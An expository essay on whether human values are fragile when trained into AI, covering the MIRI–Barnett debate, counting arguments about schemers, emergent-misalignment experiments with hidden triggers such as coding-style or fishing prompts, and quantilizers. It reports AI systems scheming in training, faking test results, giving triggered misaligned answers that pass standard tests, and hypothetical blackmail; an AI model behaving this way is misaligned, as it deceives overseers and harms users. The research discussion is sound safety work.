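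In the same essay, Yudkowsky mocked the idea of building a chess program by training a neural network on won and lost games. One commenter thought the passage had aged badly. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, one of its networks won 85% of its games against a strong amateur-level program without searching ahead. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky, noting that the full system also used search and many games against itself. Either way, this kind of learning worked better than Yudkowsky had suggested it would.

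Much of the confusion came from running together three different difficulties, which one of Yudkowsky's defenders tried to separate:

- Weak AI systems may be unable to learn concepts such as happiness.
- An AI may learn these concepts only after it has become too powerful for anyone to change its goals.
- People may not know how to make an AI pursue a concept even if it has learned that concept perfectly.

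GPT-4 was good evidence that the first was smaller than many had expected. It was also some evidence about the second, because it learned a lot about morality while people could still retrain it. It provided little evidence about the third. One of the MIRI researchers conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would get so good at language before it could match humans in general science. But Soares wrote that choosing something worth optimizing for was less than 20% of the problem, and that most of the rest was getting a powerful mind to pursue any particular goal. Someone who accepted that estimate could agree with most of what Barnett said about GPT-4 and become only slightly more optimistic.

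### Asking the model what is good

Another participant restated the argument in terms of information. In this version, designers might now be able to specify complex values with a very short piece of code that queries GPT-4 about what is good, although the complexity of those values had seemed to make them a small target that nobody would hit by chance. Barnett called this a reasonably accurate summary of his side.

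MIRI's side replied that you could also write a very short instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picks up. They argued that this instruction points to human values about as well as GPT-4 does, and nobody thinks it solves any part of the alignment problem. Calling a moral philosopher or Paul Christiano wouldn't solve it either. In their view, GPT-4 would count as progress only if it had some particular use that a telephone didn't already have.

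Critics thought the analogy missed how a language model inside the AI would differ from a stranger on the telephone. The stranger doesn't know the context, thinks more slowly than the AI, and can't answer a question about every step it takes. The language model could use the same picture of the world as the AI and follow the AI's reasoning as it happened. But the builders still have to make the AI act on the model's answers and ensure that those answers remain good when the AI has an incentive to find plans that the model wrongly approves of.

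Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, asked for concrete ways that good language skills would help people control a superintelligence. One commenter suggested making an AI think in written language so that people could read its reasoning. MIRI was already interested in this, but Bensinger doubted that it solved a major part of the problem. Yudkowsky thought the rise of deep learning had been very bad news overall because its systems are opaque, but that the possibility of human language playing a central part in their thinking improved the situation slightly.

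One contribution made the idea of a short pointer more exact by measuring a goal's complexity relative to the AI's model of the world, which matters more for training than the goal's complexity on its own. A book's text might take up a million bytes, but a 30-bit shelf number is enough to find it in a library of a billion books, since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. Similarly, if an AI already has a good concept of human welfare, a goal that refers to this concept could be very short.

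But a short description of the right goal doesn't help much if other goals that fit the training data have even shorter descriptions. Suppose training makes a goal twice as likely for every bit cut from its description. If two goals fit the data equally well and one takes five fewer bits to describe, that one is 32 times as likely to result. Another goal can also fit the data better than the right one. For example, people might train an AI on scenes they have labelled happy or unhappy. The AI could predict the labels by learning what happiness is, or by learning what looks happy to the labellers. The second concept would fit the data better, because it would also predict the labellers' mistakes.

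The argument from complexity of value is therefore weaker for an AI that learns about the world before it acquires its goals, but it still has some force. The important comparison is between the intended goal and its closest rivals, and we can learn little about that from how long the intended goal would be if written out from scratch.

Yudkowsky also didn't want to put a language model's account of morality in charge of the galaxy. Instead, he wanted an AI to value things like corrigibility, low impact and limited optimization, which he said are not in the training data because humans don't have those values. A critic replied that humans do talk about these concepts, so a language model can learn them and designers could use them as a first approximation. Learning a concept from discussions of it is probably easier than Yudkowsky suggested, but if people have mostly discussed the concept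 in theory, the training data will contain few examples of what it requires in practice.

### What people say and what they would endorse

Another commenter thought the two sides were talking past each other because they meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the other participants meant what people say when asked what they value and what they would do in various situations. MIRI meant what people would endorse if they knew much more and had thought much longer, as in coherent extrapolated volition.

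People's stated values can differ greatly from the values they would hold on reflection. In 1700, a model that reported what most Europeans said about slavery would have called it acceptable, though some of those people might have condemned it if they had known more and thought longer. A model only has to predict people's answers to report their stated values, but to work out their values on reflection, it would have to do some of the moral thinking they hadn't done. The commenter thought this was about as hard as making new scientific discoveries, and well beyond GPT-4.

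Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an unfriendly AI would want to predict accurately how people react, because it could use those predictions to persuade or manipulate them. It would have no similar use for knowing what those people would want if they knew all the facts, since the answer has no effect on what they do now. The AI might therefore learn the first and never look for the second. This seems right for a scheming AI with no interest in morality. It is less clear how far the argument applies to language models, which don't learn human concepts only in order to manipulate people.

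Soares made a related reply to Barnett. He said the hard part is finding concepts that remain good when something optimizes for them very strongly, and that you can't find these by answering many ethical dilemmas as well as an ordinary person does. He had never thought the hard part was knowing to call an ambulance when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He denied that finding such concepts requires a superhuman ethicist, but said that the way people work out which futures would be wonderful involves a lot more than their answers to dilemmas.

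Barnett found this puzzling because, if ordinary people can't identify what is worth optimizing for, either nobody can or only extraordinary people can, and neither seemed plausible to him. Soares answered that sufficiently careful humans can do it indirectly, for instance by setting up a process for working out what they would want. He thought indirection was probably the right general answer to the difficulty of describing goodness to a computer.

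He didn't think a language model could simply replace the humans in this process. Telling an AI to do whatever careful people would endorse leads to very different results from telling it to do whatever GPT-4's model of those people would endorse, because small flaws in how the model represents human reflection could build up over a long chain of reasoning. This is a version of the fragility claim applied to how people think rather than to a list of what they want.

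Barnett asked what kind of moral reflection humans could do that AI models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on data from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect upcoming models to invent an idea like coherent extrapolated volition. He admitted that this was only loosely related to the ability in question, and it would be an odd reason to fail a model, since very few humans have had such ideas either.

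Stated values may be enough for some purposes. Barnett pointed out that Yudkowsky had recommended building limited AI systems for particular tasks before attempting one that acts on its own authority. A system that helps cure cancer has to know not to kill the patients, but it doesn't need a theory of the ideal civilization. Arbital had said that aiming for a limited system might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one. GPT-4's ability to do what people meant, and to notice when a request was ambiguous, looked like clear progress on this more modest task.

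In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad raise a problem for both meanings. They observe that "human values" and "human preferences" are flexible terms whose meaning people often leave to intuition. They also think it far from obvious that AI should be aligned with human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Even if an AI learned these people's preferences accurately, that would be no reason to want them satisfied.

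### The genome as a limit on complexity

One commenter argued that the size of the human genome limits how much information inborn values can contain. If human values come from evolution, as Yudkowsky held in *Thou Art Godshatter*, then evolution must have passed them on through the genome. The genome has about three billion letters, each of which is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. Since most of the genome has nothing to do with values, inborn values must take up much less than this.

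The commenter estimates that GPT-4 is about a thousand times as large as the genome, so on Yudkowsky's own account it is unsurprising that GPT-4 has room for human values. It would be more surprising if a model much smaller than the genome represented those values accurately.

The argument shows that inborn values are not too complex for any machine to hold, though few people seem to have thought they were. Its limit of 750 megabytes is very generous, at 750,000 times the length of the 1,000-byte specification in Arbital's example. The argument also has no bearing on fragility, because a few wrong lines may ruin everything in a file of any size.

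The argument from the genome covers less of human value than it first appears to. Genes build a brain that acquires its opinions about things like privacy and music from other people and from experience, so identical twins can grow up with different religions. Reading values off the genome would mean running the whole process of development in the right surroundings, much as the short program that reruns evolution would have to run through entire histories. An adult's values could therefore contain more information than the genome supplies. Language models have an advantage here because they learn from text written by people whose upbringing had already shaped them.

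### From judgement to conduct

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and it would be a mistake to judge whether values can be learned by the limits of such an old model. But improvement in moral judgement answers only part of the question that divided Barnett and MIRI. Suppose an AI that does programming work says that faking a test result is wrong in 99 out of 100 conversations, but fakes one in 20 out of 100 jobs where this is the easiest way to finish. Another AI gives the right answer in only 90 of the conversations but fakes a result in 5 of the jobs. The second AI would be safer to employ, even though its moral judgement is worse.

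A gap of this kind doesn't show that the first model has no values. People also break rules that they sincerely accept. One commenter asked those who insist that language models merely predict human preferences, without having any, how they know this and what evidence about a model's inner workings would look different if they were wrong. When developers change a model's behavior, this could be evidence that they have changed its motivations. Another commenter replied that current models work so differently from brains that words like "wanting" may not apply to them, and that he would more readily use them for an exact emulation of a human brain.

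It may be possible to make progress without settling this. A third commenter was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences, and thought the hard part was making powerful AI care about them robustly. The AI must not care about other things that compete with those preferences, and its concern for them must carry over to new situations and hold up when it pursues its goals much harder. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could make models that users couldn't talk out of their rules, without relying on separate filters to catch bad requests and answers. All of these are claims about behaviour, so people can at least partly test them.

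Pessimists expect the competing motives to be strange. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares the view that training produces a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to lead to rewarded behaviour. Those drives could lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system or an unfamiliar situation. Such an AI might still give excellent answers about morality, because its developers rewarded those answers and many different drives could produce them.

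With machine learning, designers no longer have to list everything that matters before they start, and they can use one model's judgements to train or check another. If those judgements are good, the remaining errors will probably come less from forgotten values than from the AI not always acting on values it can recognise.

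## Which errors training leaves in an AI's values

The examples so far used hand-picked errors, such as a missing good or a thin spike. In practice, training determines which errors an AI has, so whether value is fragile depends partly on which slight errors training tends to leave.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thought that Grace and the people who answered her 2019 essay were talking past each other because nobody had defined fragility precisely. His definition starts with a situation, the motives of whoever has influence in it, and the way events unfold from there, which he calls the dynamics. Fragility is how much worse the final outcome becomes, by human standards, when those motives change slightly.

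Under this definition, whether value is fragile depends on both the change in motives and the dynamics. For example, the watering machine's fault was harmless at 3 litres a day but ruinous at 20.

Turner compared an agent that maximizes expected utility with a quantilizer, which picks at random from among its better options. The two could have the same flawed idea of human values and still produce very different futures. Disturbing the training of a system that is still learning what people value also differs from altering a finished utility function, because later training might correct the disturbance or make it worse.

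People who agree about human values can therefore still disagree about whether value is fragile. Those who expect a single maximizer to take over quickly will probably say it is, while those who expect many AI services to develop slowly, with incentives that keep any of them from going too far wrong, probably won't.

Wentworth wanted to leave the dynamics out of the definition so that people could study the fragility of human values once and reuse the answer in many scenarios. He would first ask which measures of distance make human values fragile, and then which measure fits each scenario. If one AI becomes powerful very fast, the relevant measure probably depends on which things that AI treats as similar. If AI-run companies compete in a market, two outcomes with similar profits might count as close, even if one is much worse to live in.

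Turner doubted that this got rid of the dynamics, but the two soon found a version they both liked. They take the state that a faulty utility function ranks highest, among all the states of the world that the agent can reach, and score it on the true utility function. The dynamics matter only because they determine which states the agent can reach.

Wentworth added a toy model in which value is height on a long, narrow ridge, with the best possible world at the top. The ground falls steeply to the sides of the ridge and hardly at all along it. If the agent can move the world only along the ridge, every nearby state it can reach is almost as good as the best one. But if it can also move the world sideways, a goal that places the top slightly to one side may lead to a large loss of value.

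This is the earlier squared loss with a separate weight for each direction. Suppose that ten of 1,000 directions are steep, with a weight of 100, and the other 990 run along the ridge, with a weight of 0.01. An error of size 1 adds 100 to the loss in a steep direction and 0.01 along the ridge, but about 1 on average in a random direction.

Wentworth said this model has a very long list of problems. One is that it describes only the area around the summit, not the distant states that a faulty goal might rank highest. But it does show that people need to know which direction training is likely to push an error in, as well as how large the error is.

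### Whether training picks goals by number

On a pessimistic view, training selects almost at random among the goals that fit its data. Carlsmith discussed a counting argument for this view in a report on schemers, which are AIs that behave well in training only to gain power later for some other purpose. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps with almost all of them, while other AIs need a fairly specific goal to get high reward. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well in training, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

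Carlsmith found a looser version more convincing, namely that there seem to be lots of ways for training to produce a schemer, though he admitted that this was "not especially principled". A more general version, which doesn't depend on scheming, holds that many goals would lead to good behaviour in training and that most of them would lead to something bad elsewhere. This resembles the earlier argument that good outcomes are rare because they have to meet many requirements, except that it counts goals rather than outcomes.

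Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can only memorize. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function that gets the 992 training problems right can give any answer to each of the other 99,999,008, so the number of functions that fit the data is

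19,999^99,999,008

Almost none of these functions can add. If training picked one at random, the network would fail on nearly every new problem, but real networks do learn to solve new ones.

Networks can learn functions that do well on their training data and badly on everything else. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this. On new data, these networks did no better than guessing. Many of them had internal settings very similar to those of the networks that ordinary training finds, one of which got 98.5% of new cases right. Ordinary training somehow avoids a large number of bad solutions close to the good one.

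Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that you should treat all possibilities as equally likely if you have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how you divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this problem with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then a random straight line is drawn across the circle. The puzzle is how likely the line is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

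The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it depends on how you choose the chord. It is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. In the same way, nobody can say how likely a good goal is without knowing how training selects goals.

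### Counting settings instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has used counting arguments himself, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He favours counting the possible settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions can be produced by the most settings because they leave most of the network free to vary.

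One commenter compared a network to a computer file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. A table of memorized answers might take up half the file, which leaves 4 million bits that could be anything, so 2^4,000,000 different files contain the table. A program that really does the task might take up only one kilobyte, which would leave 7,992,000 bits free. In that case, 2^3,992,000 times as many files would contain the program as the table, so a file chosen at random would be far more likely to contain the program.

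Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that networks will learn general rules. But it also makes the counting argument much harder to use, because the argument becomes one about simplicity and again depends on whether other goals are simpler than the intended one.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thinks the pessimistic conclusion still holds. He compares an AI whose specification reads "the goal is helpfulness" with one whose shorter specification stops at "the goal is", so that whatever happens to be in memory becomes the goal. If the AI understands its situation well enough to scheme, it will behave well in training whatever its goal is, so its good behaviour won't show which goal it has. If 20 random bits determine the goal and only one combination is right, the chance of getting it is about one in a million.

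But this assumes that the AI can already plan and deceive before its goal is settled. Byrnes acknowledges this, saying that if such scheming isn't a real possibility for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence for AI doom. The order seems very important, because an AI that acquires its motives while still too simple to deceive anyone will get them from the behaviour that training rewards. By the time it can scheme, its goal may already be settled.

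Byrnes's example also assumes that the goal is separate from the rest of the AI. Belrose and Pope instead think that an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that a goal is just a way for people to summarize the resulting behaviour. On this view, the way to predict an AI's goals is to look at the behaviour in its training data.

Their example is a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They think that even with a huge number of plans to choose from, the system would pick one in which the staff keep cleaning the operating room and never do the surgery, rather than one that involves blackmailing the hospital's managers. This is somewhat reassuring about scheming but not about fragility, because the patients still don't get their operations.

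### What a leftover error can look like

Langosco and colleagues (2023) give a more ordinary example of an error that training leaves. They trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right, whether or not the coin was there. When they put the coin somewhere else in just a couple of percent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin instead.

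A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay thought this was evidence against the counting argument, because the AI learned the intended goal even though a vast number of strange goals would also have fitted the new training games. Another commenter still expected that, on any reasonable estimate of what networks tend to learn, most of the likely goals that fit the data would be unwanted. The reply was that this would seem to rule out many things that already work, such as assistants that follow instructions in other languages after learning to follow them in English.

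The coin experiment provides some evidence for both sides. The error was not random, since the system learned a simple alternative to the intended goal, and a little extra data fixed it. But someone had to know what the problem was to choose the right data. Much of deep learning's good record comes from engineers noticing when a network generalizes badly, changing its data and trying again. They may not be able to do this if the error first appears in an AI they can no longer retrain.

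A defender of counting arguments, commenting on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, suggested imagining every possible setting of an enormous network. Only a tiny share of the settings that produce a superintelligence would produce a friendly one. The post's writer compared this to all the DNA that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse. Almost none of those animals would have legs, yet evolution often produces animals that do. Nobody knows how hard it would be to design a training process that makes AI systems safe as reliably as evolution produces legs.

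The defender and the writer ended up fairly close to agreement. The defender thought that almost all the work is figuring out how the details of training change the odds, and the writer agreed that counting provides some evidence. Hubinger would be happy to count the parameter settings of real networks, but doesn't think anyone understands them well enough to do it.

This also limits how optimistic the critics should be. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming isn't enough to support such a low number. They also give some reasons to think scheming is unlikely, but only in outline, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes.

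### Training a model on one bad habit

Experiments can test more directly how an error in one part of an AI's conduct affects the rest. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The trained model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although none of this was in its training data (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

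The rate depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions they chose in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect didn't appear in two controls, one where the training code was secure and one where it was insecure but the user had asked for it for educational purposes. This suggested that the model was responding more to the apparent malice of the answers than to the flawed code.

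Later work makes the educational control look weaker. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers when the question resembled the training prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), versions of a model trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 7.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.3% for versions trained on ordinary insecure code. The model gave none before either training.

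In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that the effect isn't limited to code. They produced it by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

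Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model gets only a score for each answer. A score contains much less information than a written example, so they took the result as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

### A few directions inside the model

The OpenAI team looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, each corresponding to a direction. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, then tested the effect of strengthening each one in the original GPT-4o.

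Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. The most important, named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in four open-weight models. Changing a single feature could raise the rate of misaligned answers in an aligned model to as much as 62%, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

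Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, including bad ones. Training on insecure code can strengthen a character who would write such code. That character would do other bad things too, so the model's behavior gets worse in general.

The damage was also easy to reverse on their tests. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of the model's answers were still misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice, unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

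### One big error or many small ones

These results support two different views of fragility. A few thousand examples of one kind of bad behaviour made a model worse at answering questions about money, power and human beings. Someone who thinks value is fragile could point out that a small change in training did a lot of damage.

In these models, many kinds of good behaviour got worse together and recovered together. They seem to be linked, so they may not go wrong independently. This differs from the usual examples of fragile value, in which an AI has nearly all of human value but lacks one part, such as boredom.

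Whether the errors are independent affects the earlier calculation about an AI with 1,000 values and a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. If they are independent, almost every such AI has some errors, and the average is ten. If all 1,000 values depend on one shared cause that goes wrong 1% of the time, the average is still ten, but 99 AIs out of 100 have no errors and the other one has 1,000.

If real errors are mostly of the shared kind, designers can worry less about a single missing value, and most of the danger is that the AI's whole character will be bad. That would be a disaster, but it should be easier to detect than a missing value, because many different questions could reveal it. In the OpenAI experiments, the activity of the most relevant features on one prompt was enough to tell the aligned models from the misaligned ones.

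But values don't always fail together. The OpenAI team also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow ways, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests became more deceptive even though they scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Training on different kinds of bad advice also led to different patterns of bad behaviour.

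The experiments may also exaggerate how much harm ordinary mistakes do, because a language model deliberately wrote most of the bad training answers. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on real human errors, including wrong answers to maths problems and insecure code from public projects. As long as the model remained coherent, less than 1% of its answers were misaligned. A model may be able to tell an honest mistake from a malicious answer, and only the malicious answer is typical of a villainous character.

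### What remains after repair

The repaired models may still have the error, so their quick recovery is less reassuring than it seems. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they could still give misaligned answers when the prompt shared a feature with the insecure code, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

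Mixing the good and bad examples didn't solve the problem either. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers after training on such mixtures.

| Model | Ordinary prompts, up to 90% insecure code | Coding-style prompts, 20% insecure code | Coding-style prompts, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Even 5% insecure code caused some misalignment on coding-style prompts, but someone who tested only ordinary prompts would think the good examples had almost completely cancelled out the bad ones.

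The trigger can be an ordinary topic, such as fishing. In another experiment, the models learned from recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the others were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone who was bored on a fishing trip, but gave none to someone who was bored on a road trip.

Developers can also try inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable in that context. This prevented misalignment on ordinary prompts, but prompts that resembled the instruction could bring it back, even if they meant the opposite. Training the model on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

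Dubiński and colleagues still think these methods may be worth using, since they often remove misalignment on ordinary prompts and reduce it on other prompts. But like the thin spike, an error that appears only in unusual situations is easy to miss. If one conversation in 1,000 contains the trigger, and the model misbehaves in a quarter of those, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations will miss the misbehavior about 78% of the time.

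### Different runs and different sizes

Even the same training doesn't always leave the same error. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They trained each open model twice with different random seeds, which determine the arbitrary details of a run. GPT-4o became misaligned, as before. Two of the open models became misaligned in both runs, and three others in only one.

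They also found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. By stopping training at the right moment, they could avoid the misalignment and keep an average of 93% of the skill. But this may not remove the problem completely, because under adversarial prompts Qwen3-235B, one of the two most affected models, behaved much as it would have after the full training.

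More worryingly, they found that larger models tended to be more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67, and that the only open models that became misaligned in both runs had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise reports that insecure code made all four models it tested less aligned, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. But size isn't the only factor. Wang and colleagues mention another team that got misaligned answers 40% of the time from models with only 14 billion parameters.

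Models that were better aligned at the start also worsened more. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that these models' good behaviour depends more on a single internal direction, so disturbing that direction does more damage. They acknowledge that these models might just be more sensitive to further training of any kind.

These experiments measure how easily someone can corrupt a model that already behaves well, not how many errors ordinary training leaves in it. They therefore don't show that larger models have worse values. A large model might be easy to corrupt on purpose and still have fewer errors than a small one when nobody tries to corrupt either.

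### What would settle the matter

Researchers would have to train many models in the same way and compare their values to find out which errors training leaves. They would need to test every model in the same wide range of situations, including ones nothing like its training. They could then see whether the errors occur one at a time or all together, and whether they affect things people care about a great deal.

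The existing experiments are too small to show which errors training leaves in an AI's values. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, three training runs on the same insecure code ended with misalignment rates of 5.3%, 4.3% and 2.3%. The uncertainty range for the highest rate is 0% to 15%, so the runs may not differ at all.

Rare disasters are even harder to measure. If one training run in 100 produced an AI with terrible values, three runs would include no such AI 97% of the time. Researchers would need 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. They could do that many runs with small models, but hardly with the largest ones, so they would have to work out how the errors change with model size and extrapolate.

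If the errors shrink as models get larger, including rare ones and ones that only unusual prompts reveal, training probably gets close enough to human values in the ways that matter. But if only the average error shrinks, larger models will do better on ordinary tests while their worst errors stay the same or grow. Researchers would therefore need to report the worst runs and the most harmful errors separately from the average.

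## How hard the future will be optimized, and by whom

Most proofs about ruinous proxies describe an agent that pursues its goal as far as its abilities allow. Whether real AI systems will behave this way is a separate question from what errors training leaves in them.

### Whether real agents maximize

Carlsmith doubts the usual account of extreme optimization, in which a superintelligent agent gets as much as it can of something simply because it wants it and is very capable. He thinks agents may differ importantly in how they want things, as well as in how much power they have. He also lists several assumptions that people make without noticing when they picture a paperclip maximizer.

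One assumption is that the agent has a utility function and maximizes it. The standard argument is that any other agent will lose by its own standards, for example by paying to swap A for B, B for C, and then C for A. Carlsmith doesn't think such arguments justify much confidence that all sophisticated agents will end up as maximizers. An agent may also care about how it acts. An agent that refuses to tell one lie even to prevent five others is hard to describe as ranking outcomes and choosing the best. He accepts that an AI must care about some outcomes to be dangerous in the usual way, but it can care about other things too.

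The paperclip maximizer also wants its billionth galaxy as much as its first, but another AI might get 99% of its possible utility from a tiny share of the universe. Carlsmith agrees that an agent's most resource-hungry desire will eventually determine how it uses most of its resources, as happened with the alien who wanted to fill the universe with pleasure. But an AI may not have any such desire. It may also care only about the near future, and an AI that wants to finish this week's work well has little use for resources it could own in a million years.

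Different goals don't always conflict. An agent that maximizes paperclips also satisfies an agent that wants at least one paperclip. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering could be fairly content with a universe of paperclips or rocks.

An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips does almost nothing that people value, even if it optimizes weakly, but an AI with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty has to optimize harder to do damage. Suppose it counts a misleading answer as honest if every sentence in it is true, and one draft in 1,000 is misleading in this way and pleases users more than any honest draft. The AI will mislead users about 0.5% of the time if it picks the most pleasing of five drafts, and about 99% of the time if it picks from 5,000.

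Carlsmith considers it an open question how much optimization it takes for two similar sets of values to lead to different outcomes. A wider search is one of the things that make an agent more dangerous, and designers might be able to limit it.

### Choosing from the top few per cent

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, designed the quantilizer, the mild optimizer that Turner compared with a maximizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it works. The designers begin with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action and might reflect how likely a person would be to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top share q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore picks at random from the best 10%. If q is 1, the agent just imitates people. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer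 that chooses among the things people might do.

Its main attraction is a guarantee about harm. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer throws away a share 1 − q of the probability and scales up the rest by 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

for every action. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be enormous but is never negative. The expected harm is then

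Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm from an ordinary action. A quantilizer therefore does at most 1/q times as much harm, on average, as the people it imitates. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Suppose a firm wants an AI to make money on the stock market, and one human strategy in a million would crash the market. A 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, even if every strategy that crashes the market scores extremely well. A maximizer will cause a crash every time if the best-scoring strategy does.

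The price is a lower score. If the scores of human strategies follow a standard bell curve, the trade-off looks like this.

| Share kept (q) | Average score | Highest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | no limit |

Each tenfold cut in q improves the results by less than the one before and allows ten times as much harm. For many jobs, the top 1% of human work would be good enough. But if only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer is unlikely to find it unless q is about one in a billion, and at that value the guarantee limiting harm is worthless.

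### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee covers only a single choice. If an agent picks separately from the top 10% at each of six steps, it may be up to a million times as likely as a person to carry out some particular sequence of actions. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

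*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the requirement that harm is never negative matters too. Suppose that of every 100 actions people ordinarily take, 99 each do 1 unit of good that the agent's score leaves out, and the other does 99 units of harm. On average, people do no net harm. But if the harmful action has the highest score, a 0.01-quantilizer picks it every time. The harm a quantilizer can do is unlimited if there is no limit to the good that an action can do outside the score.

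Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with faulty scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximize this score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of human players, a 0.01-quantilizer was clearly better at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied.

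Another worry is that an agent that seeks only a good enough result might get it by building a maximizer. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if the base distribution gives it very low probability. That answer becomes weaker as people delegate more work to powerful AI agents, because such delegation is then an ordinary human action.

It is also unclear how to make a quantilizer with machine learning, which a reply on Forethought's newsletter calls an open problem. The reply favours AI systems with diminishing marginal utility, which care less about each extra unit of what they want. Such an AI could still maximize expected utility, but it would have less reason to gamble on getting everything.

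Carlsmith raises a more basic doubt about whether people would want mild optimization. Setting aside uncertainty about what is right, if people had an AI with the right values, a less optimized future would just be a worse one. The case for mild optimization therefore depends on suspecting that the AI's goal is wrong.

### Measured over-optimization

Best-of-n sampling, a common way to get better answers from a language model, resembles a quantilizer. The model writes n answers, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. No answer is more than n times as likely to be chosen as it would be to appear in a single sample, so expected harm can rise by at most a factor of n. Researchers can raise n gradually and see when the chosen answers stop improving.

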